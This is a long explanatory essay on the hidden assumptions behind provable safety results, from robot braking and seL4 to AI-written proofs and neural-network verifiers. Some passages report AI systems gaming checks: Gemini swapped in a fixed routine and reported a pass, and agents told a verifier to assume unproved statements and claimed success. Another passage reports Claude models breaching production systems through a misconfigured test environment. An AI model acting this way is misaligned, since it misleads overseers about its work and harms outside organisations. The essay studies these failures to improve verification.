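# Where the difficulty hides in the assumptions of provable AI safety results

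## What does a safety proof establish, and what does it take for granted?

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system, such as a robot controller or an AI model, behaves acceptably under stated conditions. Engineers already rely on such proofs for some software whose failure would be serious, including operating systems and compilers. AI safety researchers want them for AI too, because a proof covers every case its mathematical description allows, of which there may be infinitely many, rather than only the cases somebody tested.

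The result of such a proof is a *safety guarantee*: a proved statement that a system satisfies a stated property, or violates it with at most a stated probability, if certain assumptions hold. An *assumption* is anything that must be true for the guarantee to apply and that the proof itself does not establish. Written out, a guarantee has the form

$$A_1 \land A_2 \land \dots \land A_n \Rightarrow C$$

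where the $A$'s are the assumptions, $C$ is the conclusion people care about, and $\land$ means "and". The proof settles the arrow. It leaves open whether the $A$'s are true, and anyone who wants $C$ has to find that out some other way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI scientists, mentions the condition almost in passing: formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a precise description of what it should do, "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The same agenda judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

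### A robot that stops in time

A delivery robot drives at 10 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. Its sensor detects any stationary object within 15 m ahead, at which point the robot brakes. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ takes $v/a$ seconds to stop and covers $v^2/2a$ metres on the way. Here that is 2 seconds and 10 metres, so the robot stops with 5 m to spare and provably never hits a stationary obstacle.

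The proof has six premises, so plain that a reader can miss how many there are. It assumes that the robot never exceeds 10 m/s, the brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s², braking starts immediately, the sensor detects every obstacle at 15 m, the obstacle stays still, and nothing was already closer than 15 m when the robot reached full speed.

The robot may not stop in time if these assumptions are false. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow it at only 2 m/s². It would then need 25 m to stop and would still be moving at about 6.3 m/s when it reached the obstacle. With the original brakes but a half-second delay between detection and braking, the robot covers an extra 5 m at full speed, which uses up the margin, and it stops exactly where the obstacle stands. If the motor is still accelerating the robot at 2 m/s² during that delay, the total stopping distance rises to 17.35 m. The original proof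 remains valid in all these cases, but its premises are false of the actual robot.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a grown-up version of this theorem with KeYmaera, a program for proofs about systems that mix software with physical motion. Their result has the form $\phi \rightarrow [dw]\,\psi$. If the robot starts in a state that satisfies $\phi$ (at rest, among other things), then $\psi$, a positive distance to the obstacle, holds after every possible run of $dw$, the model of controller and physics together. The controller may accelerate only while the distance to the obstacle is greater than

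$$\varepsilon v + \frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \frac{(v + A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

where $b$ is the minimum braking, $A$ the maximum acceleration and $\varepsilon$ the longest reaction delay. The first two terms are the ground the robot covers during the delay, and the last is the stopping distance again, now from the higher speed it has reached by then. (Putting in $A = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives the 17.35 m above.) Because $b$, $A$ and $\varepsilon$ are letters, one proof serves wet floors and dry ones alike, as long as somebody puts in the right $b$. Choosing it is outside the theorem. Mitsch and colleagues state plainly that verification can show the absence of bugs in a model but cannot show whether the model is realistic.

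### Four places where assumptions sit

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the step from model to reality as a formula:

$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \land (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

Here $m$ is the model and $x$ is the material that went into it, such as training data. The real system is $w$ and its real environment is $e$; $u$ stands for all four together, and $\models$ means "satisfies". A theorem prover can prove $\hat{G}$, the guarantee about the model. Getting $G$, the guarantee about the real system in its environment, also requires $A$, a set of assumptions about the system, its environment, the specification or the tools.

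"Brakes at 5 m/s²" is part of the description of the system, and such a description always simplifies. Mitsch and colleagues treat the robot as a single point and enlarge the obstacles to compensate, which is harmless if the obstacles are enlarged correctly. A description can also fail to match the system it describes. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* recounts asking an early version of Google's Gemini model to write a test for a sorting routine with a deliberately planted bug. Gemini rewrote the routine without the bug, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass. A proof about a rewritten program likewise doesn't show that the original program is correct.

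The description of the surroundings includes the assumptions that the obstacle stays put and that nobody pushes a trolley out of a side door 3 m ahead. Researchers call such a description a *world model* when it covers how a system's outputs affect the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on commitments by AI agents, draws on Smith (1985) for the point that a proof relates a system to a model, never the model to the world. A fuller description of the world is still a model, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out. Writing it down exposes assumptions and narrows the gap between model and world, but cannot certify that the gap has closed, except where people explicitly set bounds on the relevant part of the world.

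*Reality Is the Final Verifier* also lists a case in which an assumption about the environment was accidentally violated. Anthropic's Claude models were doing hacking exercises under prompts that said they had no internet access. In three of 141,006 reviewed runs, they reached the internet through a partner's misconfigured environment and got into production systems of three organisations, which they treated as part of the exercise. Nobody had proved anything about those runs, but a proof that assumed the test environment had no outside connection would not have applied to them.

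The *specification* states precisely which behaviour or outcomes count as acceptable. "Never hits a stationary obstacle" allows a robot to run over a pedestrian, so Mitsch and colleagues prove several increasingly demanding properties. *Passive safety* requires the robot to be standing still whenever a collision happens, so a robot that stops in front of an oncoming cart still satisfies it. *Passive friendly safety* also requires the robot to leave moving obstacles enough room to stop. This is closer to what people want, but the proof must assume more about the surroundings: a lower bound on the obstacles' braking power and an upper bound on their reaction time, where passive safety needed only their top speed. Even a good specification can fall short of its purpose. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of an agent that records every payment as within budget while the service it pays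 charges extra fees.

Finally, a safety proof assumes that the tools used to check it work. A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a system satisfies a specification and, where it can, produces a proof. Like other software, it has bugs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counted 9 open and 74 closed bug reports labeled "false" for Agda, a language in which mathematicians write machine-checked proofs. These bugs are ways to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. The paper also gives a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 in ACL2, another such tool, using a setting that switches off its safeguards. One reader objected that the small core of Lean, the most popular of these tools for such work, has no known holes, and another pointed to a newer Lean checker built to withstand deliberate cheating. The paper's writers could not name a case in which an obscure bug of this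 kind had misled anyone. They worry about AI systems that are rewarded for getting a proof accepted and will use any method that works.

### Sound, complete, vacuous

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if it proves every true property it is given. For example, a verifier that approves a robot only when the sensor range is at least twice the stopping distance is sound for stationary obstacles and instant braking. But it is incomplete, because it rejects the robot above, which is safe with 15 m of range when it needs only 10 m. People working on safety mostly accept incompleteness in exchange for soundness, since a false alarm does less harm than a false approval.

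A model can also be sound, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can really happen. The usual way to get a sound model is an *overapproximation*, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so that whatever one proves of the model also holds of the system. Suppose the real brakes deliver between 5 and 7 m/s², depending on the load. A model that assumes at least 5 m/s² covers every case. But if a wet floor can reduce braking to 4 m/s², that model is not an overapproximation, even if it looks cautious. Mitsch and colleagues let obstacles move in any continuous way up to a top speed, which covers erratic cyclists as well as careful ones. To simplify the arithmetic, they also require a clear square around the robot where a circle would be enough, so the required distance at the corners is up to $\sqrt{2}$ times what is necessary.

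A guarantee is *vacuous* if its assumptions can never hold together, or if its bound is too loose to rule anything out. For example, if a model assumes that a robot always moves at 10 m/s and also that it starts from rest, a sound verifier will confirm both that the robot never hits an obstacle and that it always does. A proof that the probability of a collision is at most 1 is also vacuous, because every probability meets that bound. Guarantees that hold only with some probability are often the realistic choice. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) calls them more feasible for complex systems than worst-case guarantees, though they can miss rare events.

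### Reducing a difficulty and moving it

To *discharge* an assumption is to establish it separately, by proof, measurement or construction, instead of taking it on trust. Engineers can do this for most of the assumptions about the robot. A technician can measure the braking on the worst floor in the building, a limiter in the motor limits the speed to 10 m/s, and an analysis of the control code bounds the delay. For assumptions that might fail later, Mitsch and colleagues turn their proofs into monitors that check the real robot as it drives. A monitor establishes nothing in advance, but it gives the operators a chance to notice when the model no longer fits.

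This proof is useful because it reduces the difficulty, leaving assumptions that are easier to establish than the conclusion. The conclusion that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle covers an unlimited number of approaches, so no amount of test driving could confirm it. The assumption that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² can be checked in an afternoon on a test track. A proof merely moves the difficulty when some remaining assumption is about as hard to establish as the conclusion. In the extreme case, a proof that assumes the robot never hits anything and concludes that it never hits anything is valid, and any verifier will accept it.

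If the sensor is replaced with a camera and a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules somebody wrote, the proof stays the same. It still assumes that "the robot detects every obstacle at 15 m". But this premise now has to hold for glass doors, in low sun, and for a black suitcase on a black floor, and nobody can define an obstacle in terms of pixels. If the brakes are good, the robot collides exactly when the network detects something too late, so the premise and the conclusion are nearly the same claim, and nearly all the difficulty is now in the premise. The arithmetic still matters because it shows how late a detection can be. Stopping takes 10 m, so the network must detect each obstacle by 10 m, which leaves 5 m of slack.

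The slack can be used to allow for some missed detections. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof by Yang and Ozay for controllers that lose some of their measurements. The proof assumes that at most $k$ go missing in any run of $m$. For the robot, the premise might be that the camera takes ten pictures a second and the network never misses an obstacle in more than three in a row. In the worst case, the robot then detects the obstacle 0.4 seconds late, after travelling another 4 m, and stops with 1 m left. A premise that tolerates some errors is real progress over one that tolerates none, but it doesn't cover the glass door that the network misses in every picture.

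Statistics also provide partial assurance. If the network detects all of 3,000 obstacles sampled independently and at random from those the robot will meet, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. A robot that passes a thousand obstacles a day might still miss nearly one a day. This estimate also assumes that conditions in use match those of the test, which may not be true in a different building or season.

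Researchers seldom spell out premises about perception. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on machines that combine software with physical parts and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Of the labels they gave the assumptions, 53.8% concerned the model and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception made up a smaller share for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, and explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare throughout. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be due to page limits, or to their broad label "system abstraction" covering more specific assumptions. Even so, readers will often have to work out for themselves what such a guarantee depends on.

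The following sections cover verified networks, learning agents, proofs that an AI will accept correction, and impossibility theorems. In each case, the question is again which premises are easier to establish than the conclusion and which only restate it.

### Are theorems about complicated surroundings worth having?

In a long-running debate on AI safety forums, one sceptic imagined a designer who assumes that the forces on a bridge never exceed some value $K$ and proves that it will stand. The bridge then falls through resonance, in which small rhythmic pushes add up. The sceptic argued that where many parts interact, one can either prove nothing or prove things from false premises. The need for exact mathematics makes the problem worse. An informal argument can rest on the claim that "a person who thinks for a day does no harm", which is vague and mostly true. A theorem about a neural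 network may need a precise limit on how fast the network's output changes with its input, and it is hard to find a limit that is both useful and true.

The defender thought resonance was a poor example because it follows from the ordinary equations of motion. A designer who proves the bridge stable for all forces within stated limits of strength and frequency has covered resonance, even without having heard of it. The defender argued that a proof needs reasonable assumptions, not a list of everything that can go wrong. The sceptic replied that the designer's model might leave resonance out because the designer had not thought of it.

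The defender's other argument seems stronger. Nobody can develop a Mars spacecraft by trial and error on Mars, and it takes theory to know what a test on Earth implies about the flight. A theorem with a false premise can also be useful, because one can calculate how far off the premise can be before the conclusion fails. The robot's proof assumed braking at 5 m/s², but with 15 m of range and no delay, anything above about 3.3 m/s² is enough for the robot to stop in time. If a technician measures 4 m/s² under those conditions, the conclusion still holds even though the premise is false.

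Critics and advocates of formal methods agree more than their titles suggest about where the difficulty lies. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* locates it in the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues for using Lean to oversee complex arguments by AI agents, with the verifier checking the answer and people checking the question. Miranda adds that deciding what to ask may be the part people cannot delegate. The two sides still disagree about how much the machine-checked part is worth when the unchecked part is large. It is worth a great deal for bridges, because the laws of mechanics also cover forces the designer never thought of. Nobody has equally good equations for how people will react to what an AI system tells them.

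## Where do faults remain in software that has been proved correct?

The best field evidence of where proofs fail comes from ordinary software, because people have run verified operating systems and compilers for years and researchers have tried hard to break them.

### What the seL4 proofs take for granted

seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Klein (2009) and twelve co-authors proved that its C code, about 8,700 lines, does what its specification says for every input. They assumed that five other things were correct. The project's current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, gives their status today:

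| Assumed in 2009 | Status now |
|---|---|
| Compiler, which turns the C code into machine code | Discharged on some processor types |
| Boot code, about 1,200 lines | Still assumed, though the team proved an earlier version correct |
| Hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors | Still assumed |
| Management of caches, the processor's fast temporary memory | Still assumed |
| Hardware | Still assumed |

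The team used an automatic tool to check that seL4's machine code matches its C code. The seL4 proof therefore no longer assumes that the compiler is correct, even though the team did not prove this for any compiler.

The proof also assumes that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or never overwrite the kernel. Anyone who builds a system with such a device has to verify its driver. The proof that secrets do not leak between programs assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The team knows this assumption is false. The model leaves out timing, for instance, so the theorem holds only for the channels in the model.

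According to seL4, these assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than the proof is. Searches for bugs in other verified systems support this.

### Two bug hunts

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, disturbed the network and file system while the programs ran, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

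Most of these bugs come from a false assumption. Verdi's server treated a single read from the network as a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets, so a repeated packet could overwrite new data with old. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that a small patch could therefore disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and that the broken program still passed verification.

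In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, which the proofs covered. Mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The sample is small, and the team looked hardest at source code and specifications, so it may have undercounted faults elsewhere. In a mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems can be compared fairly only with systems that received the same effort through other techniques. That is a good objection to calling verification the best use of a budget, but it doesn't affect the finding about where the bugs were.

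A study of compilers gives a cleaner comparison because it put them all through the same kind of test. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of testing with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

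One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Its faults were in parts the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, which reads the source text and was then partly unverified. Another was in the formal description of PowerPC processors, which set no limit on the width of a number inside an instruction. But in the middle end, which optimises the program, Yang and colleagues found bugs in every other compiler and none in CompCert. A 2019 post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, quotes them calling this "striking". By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

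### The philosophical objection

Forty years before that post, Lipton co-wrote a famous attack on program verification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use it in their own work. They argued that proofs about programs could never earn the same trust, because they are so long and dull that nobody would read them.

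The usual reply to this objection is that machines now check the proofs. Isabelle, the tool behind most of the seL4 proof, requires people to trust only a small amount of code, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. This answers the objection for the steps of a proof, but people still need to read the specifications. For seL4 and CompCert, people have done so. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that both went through extensive peer review and that other people built verified systems on top of them. This is very much the process De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind.

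Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) raised a different problem, the gap between a model and the world. People know how physical machines behave only from experience, so no proof can guarantee what a running program will do. Defenders of verification replied that careful verifiers had never claimed otherwise, and that the same limit applies to all applied mathematics. seL4's developers accept this limit. It seems to cause few problems for ordinary software. When CompCert's output ran on real processors, the errors that its proof excluded did not appear.

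### Proofs written by AI

Experts used to take years to write proofs like these. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

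EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of Claude's proofs for 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed input to a library. Claude proved that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory, and a Linux system that behaves as the model describes. Claude patched bugs it found along the way, and the theorems for those libraries apply to the patched code.

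Within those bounds the result is very strong, because it covers more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs under 64 MB, which no amount of testing could do. But an image library that returns the wrong picture could still satisfy the theorem, and so could one with a bug in a function that the test programs never call. Most computers and phones use other kinds of processor, which run different machine code. Other teams soon published proofs for those. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented a proof for a whole program on x86, the usual type in PCs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the messaging app Signal's protocol library on ARM, the usual type in phones.

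All three projects work on machine code, so they don't need to trust a compiler, but they need a correct model of the processor and, for whole programs, of Linux. Keles thinks this approach solves only a small part of the problem, since somebody still has to validate those models.

### Does the work move to the specification?

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal job for AI, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. The costs reported since then support this. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system took 11.4 hours and $467 to verify a cryptographic library that Signal uses. But people first had to supply a description of what each public function should do and a library of trusted mathematical facts.

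According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), nobody needs to trust the proofs or the intermediate specifications attached to the code, because the checker covers both. People do have to review the top-level specification of each algorithm. In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, a ratio of 250 to 1. Those 26,000 lines are still about three times the length of seL4's C code, although other projects can reuse the processor model.

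Verified code written by AI has failed in similar ways. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software. The verifier proved all 49,280 statements it generated about the code, but two serious defects remained. In the code that derives encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two of the fields that go into the key. The opening handshake worked, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, a standard implementation. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, the agent wrote an encoder that was right only for the smallest parameter setting. The proofs for both modules covered only run-time errors such as overflows. Philipp describes the encoder as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but the proofs did not specify the right key or the right encoding at all.

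The agents also took shortcuts. When one could not prove some statements, it set the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded code from verification in many places instead. Such gaps can be hard to spot. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examined an agent's proofs that rebuilt without errors and had no step openly marked as unproved, but relied on an unproved step in an installed library.

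People argue about where the verified part of a product ends. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, also known as CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software disputed that in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), and later put the total at sixteen in *The Verification Facade* (2026), including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. Cryspen's statement is compatible with the nine bugs in unverified code, but it is hard to defend for the rest if Symbolic Software is right about the false proofs.

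A test of lean-zip, a compression library written and verified by ten AI agents, had a similar outcome to the CompCert study. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude, which had not been told that the code was verified, ran it about 105 million times on hostile inputs. Claude found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the runtime software that every Lean program relies on, and a crash in a part of lean-zip for which nobody had proved anything. One of the library's main theorems states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This is useful to know, but it would also be true of a library that never made the data smaller.

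Specifications this loose are common. *DafnyCert* cites a study that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of specifications for coding tasks, found one that required a program to decrypt where it should encrypt, and another that no program could satisfy. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of a vacuous theorem. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The system translated it into Lean with $x$ as a natural number. No natural number satisfies the premise, so the false claim becomes provable. In another study the paper cites, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

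Some of this checking can be automated. The *DafnyCert* tool makes small changes to a program, keeps the changed versions that still verify, and runs them to look for evidence that the specification is too weak. It would catch a specification that permits too much, but could miss one that requires exactly the wrong answer, such as decryption where encryption was intended. Models of existing software are easier to test because they can be compared with the software itself. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy functions of the main Python interpreter into Lean, and tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it.

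For some properties, specifying more code takes hardly any more work. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project that translated code from one proof language to another. People defined once what counts as a correct translation, and a program then generated the specification for each piece. Anthropic and Theorem likewise took their specifications from tests that the libraries already had. This works because "does not crash" and "means the same as the original" apply to any program. But only someone who knows what a particular program is for can specify its purpose. Keles compares this to a car, where the engine has a precise job but there is no formula for the seat, and he expects specification to get harder the closer software is to its users.

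## Does a verified neural network behave as proved, and does that make it safe?

Training sets the parameters of a neural network, often millions of them, and no single parameter has a purpose that anyone could state in a specification. Researchers who verify networks therefore usually prove only that small changes to an input do not change the output.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, set out this property for networks that sort inputs into classes. Take an input $x^*$, such as a photograph, and a distance $\varepsilon$. The network is *robust* at $x^*$ if every input within that distance gets the same label:

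$$\|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) = F(x^*)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$. For photographs, the distance is usually the largest change to any one pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, every value can change by at most 2 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Researchers began studying this property because networks that classify well often fail it badly. In one case, noise too faint for people to see changed a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". Testing cannot rule out such failures because each picture has too many variants to check. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and allowing five levels for each gives more than $10^{2147}$ variants.

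### How to prove something about every nearby input

The simplest method is to calculate with ranges instead of numbers. Consider a toy network with one input and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

where ReLU, a very common component of neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others alone. For $x$ between 0 and 1, nothing is negative, so $y = (x+1) - x = 1$ every time.

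Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is at least 0.5. The first term lies in $[1, 2]$ and the second in $[0, 1]$. These bounds only show that $y$ lies between $1 - 1 = 0$ and $2 - 0 = 2$, so the proof fails. The range $[0, 2]$ is a correct overapproximation, but it is loose because the calculation treats the two terms as if they could vary independently.

Splitting the input range fixes this. For $x$ in $[0, 0.5]$, the terms lie in $[1, 1.5]$ and $[0, 0.5]$, so $y$ lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$. For $x$ in $[0.5, 1]$, the terms lie in $[1.5, 2]$ and $[0.5, 1]$, which gives the same bounds on $y$. These bounds prove the claim on both halves. In general, splitting the range into $n$ equal pieces proves that $y$ is at least $1 - 1/n$. Proving that $y$ is at least 0.99 therefore takes 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces proves that $y$ is at least 1, although this is true.

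Splitting the range takes little computation for one input, but halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once would produce $2^{3072}$ pieces. Good verifiers therefore carry formulas through the network along with the ranges. In the toy example, such a verifier records the terms as $x+1$ and $x$, subtracts them, and gets exactly 1 without any splitting. This is harder when the input to a ReLU could be either negative or positive, because the range then includes the ReLU's bend and no single straight line describes the output. The verifier can enclose the bend between two straight lines, which loses some precision, or treat each side as a separate case. The leading tools do both, and split only where the bounds are still too loose. Given unlimited time, this method can settle every question about a ReLU network, but $n$ undecided ReLUs can produce $2^n$ cases. The exact problem is NP-complete,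 as Szász and colleagues note, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

Another approach, called randomized smoothing, avoids analysing the inside of the network. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how it works. A program adds random noise to the picture many times, asks the network to label each noisy copy, and takes the most common label as the answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets at least a share $p_1$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $p_2$, that answer cannot change within the distance

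$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_1 = 0.99$ and $p_2 = 0.01$, the distance is about 0.58, for pixel values between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the shares come from a sample, and it applies to the majority vote and not to the network alone. But it works for almost any network, including very large ones.

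A distance of 0.58 allows less change than it may seem to, because it is a straight-line distance in a space with one dimension per pixel value. An attacker could use all of it to change a single value by more than half the scale, but could change each value by only 0.0015, less than half of one brightness level, if it were spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical photograph.

### Proofs use exact numbers and computers round

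The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. In the usual 64-bit floating-point format, the next number after $2^{53}$ is $2^{53} + 2$, so adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ again. Computed from left to right, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ therefore gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Neural networks consist largely of long sums, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs are processed at once. On some systems it varies from run to run.

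Careful verifiers account for their own rounding, but not for the deployed network's. They round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the range contains the exact mathematical answer. Szász and colleagues proved that this range can still miss the number that the deployed network computes. In the sum above, a verifier that adds in the second order gets the range $[1, 1]$, which contains the exact answer, but a computer that adds in the first order outputs 0. A verifier that also used the first order would get $[0, 2]$, which contains both 0 and the exact answer. When the order is unknown, there is no simple rule for choosing a safe one. Sorting the numbers by size, for instance, does not always work.

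They then tested whether verifiers would detect this. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and altered it so that its behaviour depended on how the computer ran it. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a single graphics processor with the same software, scored 98.11% when it processed ten images at once and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

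Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, in ten set-ups, on networks of this kind. A verifier counted as catching the problem if it refused to certify any of the first 100 test images.

| Verifier | Behaviour depends on number format | Depends on order of addition (easy to catch) | Depends on order (harder) | Depends on order (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (three set-ups), GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
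| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

All eight verifiers missed at least two of the four. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the "harder" column to luck, because those verifiers work with wider ranges or may happen to add in a different order. The last column is the least worrying in practice, since none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered the bad behaviour in that network. They argue that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can list every order of addition a complicated system might use.

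An attacker built these networks. Someone who trains their own network faces much less risk than a buyer who accepts a stranger's network because a verifier approved it. Rounding errors in an ordinary network are tiny and matter mainly when the network is almost undecided, but they can still make a proof false. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found pictures for which an honestly trained network broke a robustness claim that a verifier had certified.

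Szász and colleagues offer no finished remedy, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, because covering every possible environment would take too much computation. If the computer always uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of addition, and the verifier follows all three, the simple range method is sound for the deployed network. Jia and Rinard suggest networks that calculate with whole numbers, which avoid the problem.

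The assumption about the order of addition seems the easiest to satisfy of all those behind a verified network. An engineer can fix the order on a dedicated chip in a car and check that it stays fixed. This is harder on a shared cloud service, where the operator changes the hardware and batches requests from many customers, but even there the assumption is about computers, which people can inspect.

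### Verifiers have bugs too

A neural network verifier is a large program that developers tune for speed, and its mistakes are hard to notice when it wrongly reports a proof. Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but to expose a false proof, somebody has to find a counterexample that the verifier missed, and there may be no other tool that can find one.

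Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by planting counterexamples. They trained small networks to give the wrong answer at certain chosen points and the right answer wherever an attack was likely to search. They then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted point that these found. That left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and any tool that claims a proof for one of these cases must be wrong. In the two networks the team measured, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network labelled correctly, which helps explain why attacks missed them.

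Three established tools made such claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" up to 10 of the false properties, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, "proved" 29. The errors in the first two came from a library they both used, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that when a network averages over small patches of a picture, the patches never overlap. When patches did overlap, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed it. Marabou's developers suspected its link to a commercial optimisation program, but the cause of its errors remains unknown. A fourth tool, PyRAT, made no false claims on the networks it supported, and neither did Marabou's 2024 version. No tool made false claims on plain networks with the most common components.

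Because the two tools shared a library, each would have confirmed the other's false proofs, so agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it looks.

The field's annual competition gives the best picture of its current state. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The regular track had 3,373 problems, most with a time limit of a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect result for it.

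The oldest problems in the set concern small networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. When researchers first posed them, some took days to solve, and attempts on others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186, often in a couple of seconds per problem.

The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems about it. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of the 200 problems about two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, even though the competition's proposers had cut down their layers to make them easier. These transformers have the same basic design as today's language models. Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

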